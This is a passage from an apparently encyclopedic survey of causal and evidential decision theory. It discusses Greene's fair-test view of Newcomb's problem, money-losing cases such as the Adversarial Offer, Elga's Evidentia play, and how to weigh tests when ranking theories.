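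Greene suggests treating decision problems as imaginary experiments. If the experimenter varies only the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing adds $1,000. The experimenter could instead vary the theory that people follow, before the predictor examines them, and then those whose theory recommends one-boxing get about $1 million. On this view, causalists who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about what to vary. Greene prefers to vary the theory. He sets conditions for a fair test, including that the agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that nobody rewards or punishes them simply for holding their theory.

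Varying the theory can favor a different choice from following the evidence. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Non-smokers are healthier on average, but adopting a theory that forbids smoking wouldn't remove anyone's lesion. It would only deprive people of a pleasure, so a theory that lets them smoke does better in Greene's experiment.

The money-losing cases in this section and the Adversarial Offer can all meet Greene's conditions, and neither causal nor evidential decision theory does best in all of them. An agent does best by declining the seller's boxes (which yields $0, against −$0.25 on average for buying), looking at the light and taking the box for free in Wells's game, saying "Up" both times in Weatherson's game, and keeping John's dollar. An agent who selected a whole policy by its results could do all of this and also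 take one box in Newcomb's problem. Soares and Levinstein defend a theory of roughly this kind, and Isaacs and Levinstein agree that its followers would refuse to pay for the red light. Weatherson accepts that defenders of such theories can still appeal to riches, because these theories already judge an act by the policy it belongs to.

Causalists can propose another measure of success. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) describes a two-boxer who comes to believe that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates in the long run, not the wealth she ends up with. This measure suits the two-boxer, who adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left her. It is less clear how it could help someone who pays a dollar for a box that is probably empty.

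Elga is more cautious about what people can learn from such cases. His play has a second professor, Evidentia, who prepares to give her guest an electric shock for the guest's own good. Last week a very accurate machine predicted whether she would do it. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the guest twenty equally painful shocks, so shocking the guest now would be strong evidence that those twenty never happened. Evidentia also covers her ears so that the guest can't tell her about last week. To most people she looks as foolish as Causey with his outlets, but Elga points out that the two decisions have the same structure, so a theory that implies one is irrational also implies the other is rational. He concludes that the details of the stories mislead people in at least one case, and that a defender of either theory should explain why the opposite verdict is so tempting.

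Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. If so, ranking theories by success requires deciding which tests to include and how much each one counts, and the payoff of 400 in Weatherson's game shows how easily those choices can change the winner. Oesterheld and Conitzer's practical argument suggests giving more weight to situations that other people have a reason to create. By that standard, the Adversarial Offer matters more than Newcomb's problem, where the organizer gives money to everyone who plays. John's case would also count, since a kidnapper who could erase memories would collect about $1,090 from every thousand evidentialists he captured.
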